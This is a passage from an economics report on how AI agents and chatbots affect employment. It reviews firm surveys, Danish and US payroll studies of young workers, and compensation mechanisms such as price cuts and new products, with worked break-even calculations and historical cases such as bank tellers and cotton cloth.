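| High-skill services | −0.51% | −272,000 |
| Finance | −1.20% | −111,000 |

Finance has the largest expected percentage loss, in line with the Italian evidence from the 1990s. Firms with at least 500 employees expected to cut their headcount by 0.7%, while small firms expected almost no change. Executives expected the share of their workforce in routine clerical work to fall by 2.2 percentage points by 2028, and the share in skilled technical work to rise by 1.4 points. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, based on a December 2025 survey, found that Canadian firms also expected small net job losses over three years.

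Baslandze and colleagues compared two measures of productivity, and the gap between them helps to explain why AI had had so little effect by 2025. Executives asked directly thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% that year, but the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. Two-thirds of the perceived gain had therefore led neither to higher sales nor to fewer jobs. Baslandze and colleagues think sales will rise later, which is consistent with the executives' forecasts for 2026. The executives may also be overestimating what AI has done for them.

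Surveys like these can detect effects that an executive has noticed and attributes to the firm's own use of AI. They miss customers lost to a rival that uses AI, and they leave out firms that have closed or not yet opened. Baslandze and colleagues show, reassuringly, that financial executives forecast their firms' sales, prices and wages quite accurately. However, a firm's accounts never show how many people it would have employed without AI, whereas they do eventually show its sales.

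### Comparing users with non-users

Economists can avoid relying on executives' judgement by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, using data on more than 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and the US. Successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI, so the economists predicted each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate among similar American firms. They found that AI raised labour productivity by 4% and did not reduce employment in the short run.

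Extra output at these firms therefore seems to have offset all the displacement. This result is more favourable than executives expect and closer to the older evidence on manufacturers.

One weakness of the method is its assumption that American adoption rates are related to European employment only through AI. If demand for a service is booming in both America and Europe, American firms may adopt more AI while European firms hire more people, and the estimate would then include hiring that AI did not cause. The method also counts only jobs at the firms that adopt AI, so it cannot show how much of their extra output replaced competitors' output.

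The two studies also differ on where productivity gains come from. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute them to capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, while Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% to it. Accounting may explain part of the difference, since many firms in the American survey rent AI by subscription and record it as a running cost.

The most detailed comparison comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024 about their use of AI chatbots. The workers were all in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including accounting, office clerical work, software development and customer support. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024, and compared how adopters and non-adopters had fared since ChatGPT's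 release in November 2022.

Workers who used chatbots had not diverged from other workers in earnings or hours, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not diverged from other workplaces in total hours. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% on any of these measures. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 85% said they spent the saved time on other job tasks.

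A 2% margin is narrow for this kind of research, but it is too wide to detect the 0.7% cut that executives expect over three years, or the 1% or 2% saving that earlier process innovations typically brought in developed countries. The Danish result does rule out a large and immediate loss of work at offices that gave their staff chatbots.

Comparisons between users and non-users also cannot detect effects that reach both groups equally. If companies start writing their own advertisements with a chatbot instead of paying an agency, agencies lose work whether or not they use chatbots themselves, so comparing one agency with another would not reveal the loss. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for signs of such wider effects and found none. The 11 occupations they studied kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-adopters said chatbots had not affected their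 pay.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The clearest sign of job losses is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records up to June 2026 from ADP, a US payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with.

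Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to their less exposed peers, young people in exposed occupations therefore had

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

fewer jobs than if the two had grown at the same rate. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Nor did the data show widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

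The 19% figure counts some changes twice, as does the comparison between an adopting firm and its rival. A graduate who becomes a nursing assistant instead of a bookkeeper lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of young people's jobs that AI has destroyed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, but employment grew in every older group, so it might have grown for this group too without AI.

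The losses came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. Suppose a firm has 100 junior staff, of whom 30 leave or move up each year, and it normally hires 30 replacements. If it hires only 20, it has 90 junior staff a year later without dismissing anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the departure rate of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen at least as much as in the least exposed occupations, but firms were hiring fewer of them. They also cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates, so the pattern may not hold everywhere.

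Counts of layoffs will miss most of an adjustment like this one. Even during such an adjustment, experienced staff can truthfully report that nobody at their firm has lost a job to AI.

Employment in the exposed occupations also varied with how people used AI. The study used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly handed tasks over to the model from those in which they mostly worked alongside it. Where handing tasks over was more common by one standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations differ), employment of the youngest workers grew by about 10 percentage points less. Working alongside AI had no clear effect on the youngest workers' employment, and where it was more common, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. This is what one would expect if AI acts as a labour-saving process in some occupations but not in others.

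### The dispute over causes

Occupations exposed to AI differ from the rest in many other ways. They are mostly office jobs, they employ more graduates, and more of the work can be done from home. The table shows how the estimated gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when the regression controls for some of these differences. The figures are for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

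| Differences between occupations that the regression allows for | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 (5.3) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) |

Interest rates are a popular alternative explanation because they started rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But allowing for interest rates hardly changes the result, because the occupations most sensitive to them include construction, where exposure to AI is low. The three economists made a similar case in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may not capture how the latest increases affected office work.

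The dispute over remote work is less settled. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found an effect of AI exposure. They suspect that the different data explain the different results.

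Controlling for education makes the largest difference, halving the gap and leaving it only weakly significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect of AI itself. These explanations are hard to distinguish with the data because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the education control as the ends of a range.

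The timing also leaves doubt about whether AI caused the decline. During the pandemic, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell back to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. If the decline had only been the end of a temporary boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points. AI is therefore a plausible cause, but this pattern doesn't rule out other lasting changes, and the paper calls its results descriptive rather than causal.

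The decline may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services, where agents seem most useful, the two sources show similar gaps of 23.1 and 21.3 points.

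Palmer (2026) reports in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that some recent graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession. The wider pattern does not depend on computer science, since leaving out computer occupations barely changes the payroll estimate.

Denmark offers the most direct challenge to the AI explanation. Early-career employment in several exposed occupations has declined there too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign that it declined more at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. Young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from a starting level of around 8%. The estimates rule out an effect of more than a third of a point at adopting workplaces, and 43% of workplaces had adopted. Adoption could therefore explain at most

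0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points,

or about a quarter of the decline.

This is good evidence that the use of chatbots inside firms did not cause most of the early decline in Denmark, but it is less decisive about AI as a whole. If firms stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, non-adopters may have cut back as much as adopters. The estimates also do not rule out a noticeable effect, since a third of a percentage point is about 4% of early-career jobs at a workplace where they make up 8% of jobs. The Danish records end 18 months before the American data.

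The American study, by contrast, has recent data, but the firms in ADP's records are anonymous. The researchers couldn't check whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI, so they compared states instead. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people used Claude most. Those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

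### Missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report, covers office work as a whole. The Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, wrote it with RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. According to Irwin and Brown's account of the report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

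The report also attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share in the wider economy hardly changed.

The 1.5 million shortfall is a weak measure of AI's effect because it assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without AI. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total. White-collar employment growth that was 0.7 percentage points a year slower since 2019 than before, for any reason, would produce about the same gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible contributors.

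The fall in white-collar jobs since 2023 can be measured without assuming a trend, but it seems to conflict with the payroll data, in which employment grew by 4% even in the most exposed occupations. This may be partly because Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main sample includes only firms that were present throughout, which tend to grow faster than average. White-collar jobs and exposed occupations are also not quite the same group. Still, a forecaster who relies on either figure alone could get the direction of change in office employment wrong.

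### Assistants and agents

None of these studies separates agents from other kinds of AI. The Danish records cover chatbots, which help workers who stay in charge of each step. The executives answered questions about AI in general around the turn of 2026. If the length of task the best models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, it grew about sevenfold between January and November 2026. Many of the executives' forecasts may therefore rest on experience with much less capable systems.

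The nearest thing to evidence on agents is the finding that young people's jobs declined where users handed tasks over to Claude. Handing over a task distinguishes an agent from an assistant, although many of the conversations probably involved a single request. The result also holds in later data, which include work that firms' own software sends to the model as well as people's conversations, though the coefficient is slightly smaller, about 8 percentage points instead of 10.

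The gap reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or about 0.5 points a month, and grew by another 4 points in the following 11 months, or about 0.4 points a month. If agents had begun to displace young workers on a large scale by mid-2026, the gap should have widened faster as agents spread. That it didn't is only weak evidence against a sudden break, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool and a cut in hiring takes time to reduce the number of staff.

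To isolate the effect of agents, economists would need to know when each firm connected them to its systems. Acharya and colleagues had such records for earlier AI products. With similar records for agents, economists could link them to payroll data on workers' ages and occupations to see whether junior hiring falls after a firm installs an agent, and whether it also falls at the firm's competitors.

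### New products and the labour they need

The results for users fit the weaker reading of what premise 1 says about process innovation. AI seems to save some labour, the largest job losses so far are where people hand tasks over to it, and the effect on a typical firm's total employment is too small to detect. It is much harder to tell from this research whether AI also creates jobs through new products.

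Baslandze and colleagues asked executives why their firms had invested in AI. On a scale from 0 to 4, improving production efficiency scored 2.9 on average, developing or improving products 2.3 and reducing labour costs 2.0. But firms that rated new products as very important reported gains in revenue per worker that were 0.8 percentage points larger in 2025 than those of other firms that had invested in AI. They expected the difference to be 1.2 points in 2026. Firms that mainly wanted to cut labour costs reported no significant extra gain.

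The paper concludes that AI has so far benefited firms mainly through innovation and demand, which supports the optimists' objection to premise 2. But higher revenue per worker doesn't necessarily mean more jobs. With a β of 1, a new product raises revenue and employment in the same proportion, so revenue per worker doesn't change. A rise in revenue per worker suggests that AI-assisted products need less labour than usual for the same sales, which would put β below 1. It could also mean that the firms haven't finished hiring, or that they also used AI to improve their processes. The correlation is consistent with all three explanations, and β was close to 1 in nearly every earlier study.

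Other new jobs fall outside the data. The payroll sample has few firms with fewer than ten employees, and the executives all work at established companies, so neither provides much evidence about start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of AI use describe existing tasks and only partly reflect new products and new kinds of work. None of the studies estimates employment at the companies that sell agents, or β for services built on those agents.

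## The mechanisms that can replace lost jobs

An agent that saves labour also saves the firm money, and how many of the lost jobs are replaced depends largely on how the firm uses that money. It can cut prices, pay for the agent itself, keep the money as profit or share it with the remaining staff. Each of these uses can create jobs, so economists call them compensation mechanisms. Premise 3 of the pessimistic forecast is that compensation will be partial or slow. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz set out the conditions under which each mechanism works, and checking whether agents meet those conditions is one way to test whether compensation will be partial.

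### Lower prices

A firm that needs less labour has lower costs. Competition pushes it to cut its price, customers buy more, and the firm needs more workers again. This effect is weaker where a few firms dominate the market, because they can keep much of the saving, and where customers already have as much as they want, because a lower price sells little more.

A short calculation shows how strong the response has to be. Suppose agents cut the labour needed per unit of output by x.

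1. Labour makes up a share s of unit cost, so the saving in wages lowers unit cost by sx.
2. The agent costs money too. If it adds k, as a share of the old unit cost, unit cost falls by sx − k.
3. Firms pass on a share τ of the saving (the pass-through), so the price falls by τ(sx − k), taking the price to be close to unit cost.
4. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, customers buy ετ(sx − k) more.

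Adding the labour saved to the extra sales gives

change in jobs ≈ −x + ετ(sx − k).

Take x = 20%, s = 0.6, k = 2%, τ = 0.8 and ε = 1.5, all invented for illustration. The saving in wages lowers unit cost by 12% and the agent adds back 2%, so unit cost falls by 10%. The price falls by 8%, sales rise by 12%, and employment changes by

−20% + 12% = −8%.

To keep every job, sales would have to rise by 20%, so ετ would have to be 20 ÷ 10 = 2. With a pass-through of 0.8, the elasticity would have to be 2.5. The rule adds percentages that should strictly be multiplied, so it somewhat understates job losses when changes are large. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.12 gives a loss of 10.4% instead of 8%.

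The model of Harrison and colleagues has a lower threshold because it assumes that a new process saves every input in the same proportion. A 20% gain in efficiency then lowers unit cost by the full 20%. The rule becomes −x + ετx, and employment breaks even when ετ is 1. With the same pass-through and elasticity as before, employment would rise by 4%. An agent mainly saves labour, while the firm still pays for its premises, materials and equipment, so each percent of labour saved lowers the price by less. An elasticity of 1.4 to 1.5, which was enough to prevent a fall in employment for manufacturers in that model, would not be enough with agents.

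The table shows the break-even point for a 20% cut in labour per unit under different assumptions.

| Labour's share of unit cost (s) | Added AI cost (k) | Fall in unit cost | ετ needed to keep every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 1.0 |
| 80% | 2% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 60% | 7% | 5% | 4.0 |
| 30% | 2% | 4% | 5.0 |

For a given cut in labour, an expensive agent is worse for employment than a cheap one because it leaves less room to lower prices. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) reach a similar conclusion about automation in general. A machine that is only slightly better than the workers it replaces raises productivity little, so it may reduce the demand for labour, especially if those workers' wages were low.

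AI costs can be substantial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company where monthly spending on one coding agent rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (an assumed figure) and labour is 60% of unit cost, spending $856 on the agent adds roughly 3% to unit cost.

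The rule also applies to a single occupation, with s as that occupation's share of the firm's costs. Suppose clerks account for 5% of a manufacturer's costs and agents cut the clerical work per unit by 20% at negligible expense. Unit cost falls by only 1%, sales rise by about 1.2%, and clerical employment falls by about 19%. Much office work is like this, since customers are buying the product and not the office work behind it. Lower prices can bring back few of those jobs unless the firm decides to use more clerical work per unit than before.

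### Why a market responds less than one firm's customers

If only one firm cuts its price, it also wins customers from its rivals, but that gain disappears if every firm does the same. Suppose an accountancy firm lowers its fees by 8% and its business grows by 12%, with 8 points taken from other accountants and 4 points from work that clients would not otherwise have bought. The firm's elasticity is 1.5, but the market's is only 0.5. If agents let all accountants lower their fees by 8%, each firm's business grows by only 4%, and the rule gives a job loss of 16% instead of the 8% implied by the firm's elasticity.

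When all firms make the same saving, stronger competition leads them to pass more of it on in lower prices. But even if they pass on all of it, a market demand elasticity of 0.5 leaves employment 15% lower. The elasticity inferred from Harrison and colleagues' data describes individual firms, so it probably overstates how much demand would respond to a technology that a whole industry adopts.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026) describes a study of firms that adopted early forms of AI between 2010 and 2023. These firms grew faster than others in their industries, by enough to add workers even in jobs where AI could do more of the tasks. Some of that growth may have come from taking business from slower competitors.

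### Cloth, steel and cars

The market's elasticity can also change over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) traces American production of cotton cloth, steel and cars over one to two centuries. In the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labour. The pattern later reversed. Makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, while steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000.

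Bessen explains both phases with one model. Labour is the only input, so the price is the wage divided by output per worker, and a 1% gain in productivity changes employment by ε − 1 percent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. These are his estimates, which he calls very rough:

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
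| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

The elasticity of demand falls because people value different uses of a product differently. In the early nineteenth century, the average adult owned one set of clothes, according to VoxEU's *Automation and jobs*, so cheaper cloth filled a large unmet need. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had plenty of clothes, and a further price cut added only a little demand, for uses such as curtains. In one version of Bessen's model, the elasticity is proportional to the price, so it halves when the price halves.

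Bessen's model fits the history closely, but three goods are a small sample, and all three became mass-market products. A product that never found a large market would not show the same early boom. The model also leaves out close substitutes and costs other than labour, so the threshold for agents should be above 1.

The effect of AI agents on jobs will differ between services. Many tenants have never been able to afford a lawyer, so people might buy much more legal advice if it became cheap, as they did with cloth in 1810. But a company needs only one set of annual accounts, however little they cost. Bessen reports that employment of paralegals rose as law firms adopted software that searches documents for evidence.

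He also notes that if a machine replaces people completely, an x of 100%, no increase in sales brings back jobs. Complete replacement has been rare. Bessen attributes the disappearance of only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operators, largely to automation by 2010. He expected AI to automate only some of the tasks in most jobs, but he limited that forecast to the following ten or twenty years and based it on systems that failed at much of what agents now do.

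### Bank tellers before and after 2010

People who expect compensation to be complete like to cite bank tellers. The first American cash machine opened on Long Island in 1969, and there were about 100,000 by 1990, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015). The machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban branch from about 21 to 13, according to Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*. After that 38% cut, banks needed 62% more branches to keep the same number of tellers. Cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more, and tellers took on new work such as solving customers' financial problems. The number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2010, according to *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

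Cash machines do not fully explain the growth in bank branches. Many states relaxed their limits on branches during the 1980s and 1990s, as Conversable Economist points out, so banks might have expanded anyway. The case shows that employment can hold steady or rise alongside a large saving in labour, but it does not establish that the saving caused the new branches.

Since 2010, teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. (Its figures imply fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010, so the institute probably defines the job more narrowly than the Ford School does.) The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects another 13% decline by 2035.

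In *Vanguard Chief Economist*, Schickling (2026), an economist at the investment company Vanguard, blames mobile banking. Phones removed the reason to visit a branch, whereas cash machines had automated one task there. By 2025 only 9% of customers mainly used branches, down from 36% in 2007. Schickling argues that AI is still in the cash-machine phase because it automates tasks and leaves the organisation of work largely intact.

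That may be true of an assistant that drafts replies for a bank's staff, but an agent that handles a customer's whole request is closer to mobile banking. Another reason for doubt is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects improved cash machines to reduce the number of tellers per branch again, and this time the number of branches is falling too. A technology that once accompanied job growth can accompany job losses when demand for the related service has stopped growing.

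Even when new jobs replace lost ones, the people displaced may benefit little. Banks hired more loan officers and credit analysts as branches changed, but only 4% of tellers now move into higher-paid roles such as loan officer, according to the Burning Glass Institute.

### Does cheaper code mean more software?

Agents spread early among software developers, so software is a good place to look for extra output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier. Together, autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents raised commits, the sets of changes that developers save, by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions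 that users can install, rose by only 30%.

If developers' hours stayed the same, labour per commit fell by 1 − 1 ÷ 2.8 = 64%, but labour per release fell by 1 − 1 ÷ 1.3 = 23%. A forecaster who uses 64% as x will greatly overestimate the labour saved on the product that customers get. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, so extra code is of limited use without extra human work.

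The economists also looked for extra demand in four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Cheaper development had therefore not yet expanded this market, perhaps because the new apps were poor or because people need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies buy or build for themselves, where unmet demand may be larger. The developers also chose when to adopt AI, so AI may not have caused all of the measured effects. However, those effects were much larger and more lasting than the effects of two non-AI tools that the economists used for comparison.

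The company that He and colleagues studied had set its developers a target of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) they completed. Among the 564 of 802 developers who were active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level by April 2026. The researchers' more cautious estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase. The changes also became larger, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting up their work.

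The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. Since the number per developer only doubled, about 50% more people must have been submitting code. He and colleagues do not say how many of the additional people were new hires, and managers who had written little code before gained more than anyone else. Still, the firm does not look like one that needed fewer programmers because each one produced more. The study did not measure sales, so it does not show that customers paid for the extra code.

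### New machinery

Making chips, building data centres and developing AI models can create jobs that replace some of those lost to agents. This mechanism can offset only a fraction of the loss, because a firm buys a machine only if the machine costs less than the labour it saves. In the worked example, the firm saves 12% of its unit cost in wages and spends 2% on the agent. Even if all of the 2% went to wages at the same rates of pay, it would fund only a sixth as many jobs as were lost. In practice, part of it goes to electricity, equipment and the supplier's profit, and some of the jobs may be abroad.

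Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz add two limits. Makers of machines adopt labour-saving technology themselves, as AI companies clearly do with coding agents. New equipment also offsets no job losses when it only replaces old equipment, which Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz consider the most common case. Similarly, a firm that cancels its old software to pay for an agent sends no additional money to suppliers.

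AI companies can temporarily spend far more than their customers save, because they build data centres ahead of demand. This spending supports construction jobs, but running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one.

### Profits, wages and incomes

The part of the saving that firms do not pass on becomes profit, 2% of unit cost in the example. Reinvesting this profit can create jobs, but only if the investment requires workers, and firms with pessimistic expectations may wait to invest. Firms can also put the gains from AI into more AI. The software company's spending on its coding agent per developer, for example, rose about twentyfold in nine months. Any saving kept as profit does not lower prices, so a forecaster who assumes full pass-through cannot also add jobs from reinvested profits.

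If displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages fall, and employers have a reason to use people where they would otherwise use machines. This preserves employment, but it makes workers poorer. It also requires flexible pay and work that people and machines can share in different proportions. Lower wages may also reduce hiring, since workers who earn less spend less, and firms that expect weak sales hire fewer people. The mechanism is even less promising if the price of agents keeps falling, because wages then have to keep falling too.

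Higher incomes can create jobs in other industries. Employees who share in productivity gains spend more, and customers who pay less for one product have money left for others. Lower prices help other industries more when sales of the cheaper product rise only a little. If its price falls by 8% and people buy 4% more, they spend about 4% less on it and can spend the difference elsewhere. If they buy 12% more, they spend about 3% more on it and have less for everything else. Jobs lost in one industry can therefore reappear in another, as Autor and Salomons found for productivity gains before 2007.

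Whether these mechanisms replace the jobs lost to AI agents depends a lot on who receives the gains and what they buy. An office worker who spends the savings on restaurant meals supports more employment than a shareholder who spends them on computing power. Each of the conditions these mechanisms require could be met, but adopting agents doesn't guarantee any of them.

### What the tests found

Few economists have tested the mechanisms together, because this requires a model of the whole economy. Vivarelli (1995) tested them together for Italy and the United States between 1960 and 1988. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that lower prices were the most effective mechanism in both countries. In the United States, where product innovation was more common, technological change was associated with higher employment overall. In Italy, the mechanisms together did not make up for the jobs lost to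 new processes.

Simonetti, Taylor and Vivarelli (2000) applied the same model to the United States, Italy, France and Japan between 1965 and 1993. Lower prices and higher incomes were the strongest mechanisms. Higher incomes mattered most in Europe until the mid-1980s, while pay closely followed productivity. Lower wages mattered in the more flexible American labour market. New products clearly created jobs only in the United States.

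These results support premise 3 for Italy but not for the United States, so whether compensation is partial may depend on the economy and its institutions. The evidence is also old and comes from only a few countries. Vivarelli, who worked on both studies, and Arenas Díaz concede that economists have only crude measures of technological change across a whole economy, and that the many links involved make the results hard to interpret.

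### New products and new tasks

The remaining mechanism is the creation of new work. In earlier sections this appeared as product innovation, with jobs that depend on new sales and on how much labour they need. Acemoglu and Restrepo approach it through tasks instead. Making a shirt, for example, involves designing, spinning, weaving, accounting and selling, and people or machines can do each of these. Technology then changes the demand for labour in three ways:

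- The displacement effect is the loss of work when machines take over tasks that people did.
- The productivity effect is the extra demand for people in the remaining tasks when cheaper production raises output.
- The reinstatement effect is the extra demand for people when new tasks appear that they do better than machines.

In the simplest version of the model, tasks lie on a line from N − 1 to N. Machines do the tasks up to a point I and people do the rest, so labour's share of the tasks is N − I. If N is 1 and I is 0.4, people do 60% of the tasks. Automation that raises I to 0.5 reduces their share to 50%. If new tasks then raise N to 1.1, the oldest tasks are dropped and people's share returns to 60%.

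Workers' total pay equals the value of output times labour's share of it. In the simplest version, labour's share of output equals its share of tasks, so if that share falls from 60% to 50%, output must rise by 20% (0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2) to keep total pay the same. The paper does not model how a change in total pay divides between the number of workers and their wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the framework to the United States and found stronger displacement and considerably weaker reinstatement in the three decades before 2019 than in the decades before that. They inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of income within industries, after allowing for changes in relative costs, so anything else that changed labour's share could distort the result.

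Autor, Chin and colleagues measured new work more directly in *New Frontiers* (2024). They compared successive editions of an index of about 30,000 job titles that US Census staff use to classify people's answers about their jobs. Each edition adds titles, such as fingernail technician in 2000 and solar photovoltaic electrician in 2018. The economists then used patent texts to distinguish augmentation inventions, which resemble what an occupation produces, from automation inventions, which resemble the tasks its workers perform.

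New job titles appeared mainly in occupations with many augmentation inventions. Automation inventions did not lead to new titles, even though the two kinds tend to affect the same occupations. Employment grew with augmentation and shrank with automation. To check that the inventions were the cause, the economists predicted patents from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held. Their estimates also suggest that automation has eroded labour demand more strongly since 1980, while augmentation's positive effect has not strengthened. They caution that their measures are too imprecise for a firm conclusion about this change.

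This fits the optimists' expectation that innovations create work, but only for some innovations. Augmentation in this sense is close to product innovation, and automation is close to process innovation. The augmentation that most American firms reported to the Census Bureau is different because it need not involve new work. The share of people in new job titles overstates how many jobs innovation added, because many of those people would otherwise have worked under an old title.

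Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz think the task framework presents old ideas too optimistically. They regard its productivity effect as the old mechanism of lower prices, which also depends on competition and elastic demand, and its reinstatement effect as the old mechanism of new products. They also object that the framework does not separate product from process innovation, makes automation depend largely on the cost of labour relative to machines, and neglects weak demand.

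The criticism of neglected conditions is fair, and the break-even rule shows how much they matter. But the charge of optimism goes too far, since Acemoglu and Restrepo stress that higher productivity does not always raise the demand for labour. A new product creates jobs only if people do the tasks it requires, and their framework makes this assumption explicit, while the older list of mechanisms does not.

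### Whether agents will do the new tasks too

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model assumes that people have an advantage in every new task, though they acknowledge in a footnote that machines may be better at some. That simplification was reasonable for a weaving machine, which could not learn to design shirts, but agents put it in doubt. An agent built on a general-purpose model can attempt a new office task as soon as somebody describes it. Autor and colleagues cannot settle whether people have this advantage, because they count new job titles and do not measure new tasks that went straight to machines.

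Checking code written by agents is an early example of new work that people share with AI. At the software company, the share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of the code and more often approved it without commenting.

In this example, some of the new work still went to people. The number of pull requests tripled, so people reviewed more of them in total even though agents did most of the additional checking, and the number of employees who did reviews grew by half. This division of work may be the most likely outcome for a while, since the estimates of Demirer and colleagues suggest that AI output still needs human effort to become a finished product.

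The objection is strongest for professional work done at a computer. Autor and colleagues found that since 1980, new work has arisen mainly in highly paid professional occupations and secondarily in low-paid services. Agents can compete for the professional tasks, but not for services such as manicures or bathing elderly patients. Demand for personal services has also grown more with population changes than with technology. If agents took most of the new professional tasks, the new work that replaces lost jobs would increasingly be in services that pay less than the office jobs lost.

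## Why losses can appear before gains

Even if new products eventually create as many jobs as agents eliminate, the new jobs may come years after the losses. A company with a support queue can connect an agent to it and soon need fewer staff, because it already has the customers, the questions and a standard for a good answer. A founder who uses the same agent to write a new accounting program gets the code sooner, but still has to test it, make it reliable and win customers before the business needs many employees.

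Suppose agents remove 10 jobs at existing firms immediately, and new products add 2 jobs a year for six years. Employment is 6 jobs lower after two years, back to its old level after five, and 2 jobs higher after six. A study in year two would find a clear loss, even though the new products eventually more than compensate for it.

Esposito and Zhang, researchers at micro1, give the fullest account of this delay. They model it and look for it in the computing era and in recent US data.

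### The computing era

Between 1978 and 1998, employment at US firms that existed before 1978 fell by 5.7 million, to 62.0 million. At firms that entered from 1978 onwards, it rose from 2.6 million to 45.7 million, by then 42% of all payroll jobs. Five years after entry, the firms that started in a given year still employed about 80% as many people in total as they had at the start, even though some had closed.

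To look for a link with technology, Esposito and Zhang compared 84 industries by their exposure to automation, measured by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched the work people did in each industry. The table shows how employment differed in an industry with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 employment, with standard errors in brackets.

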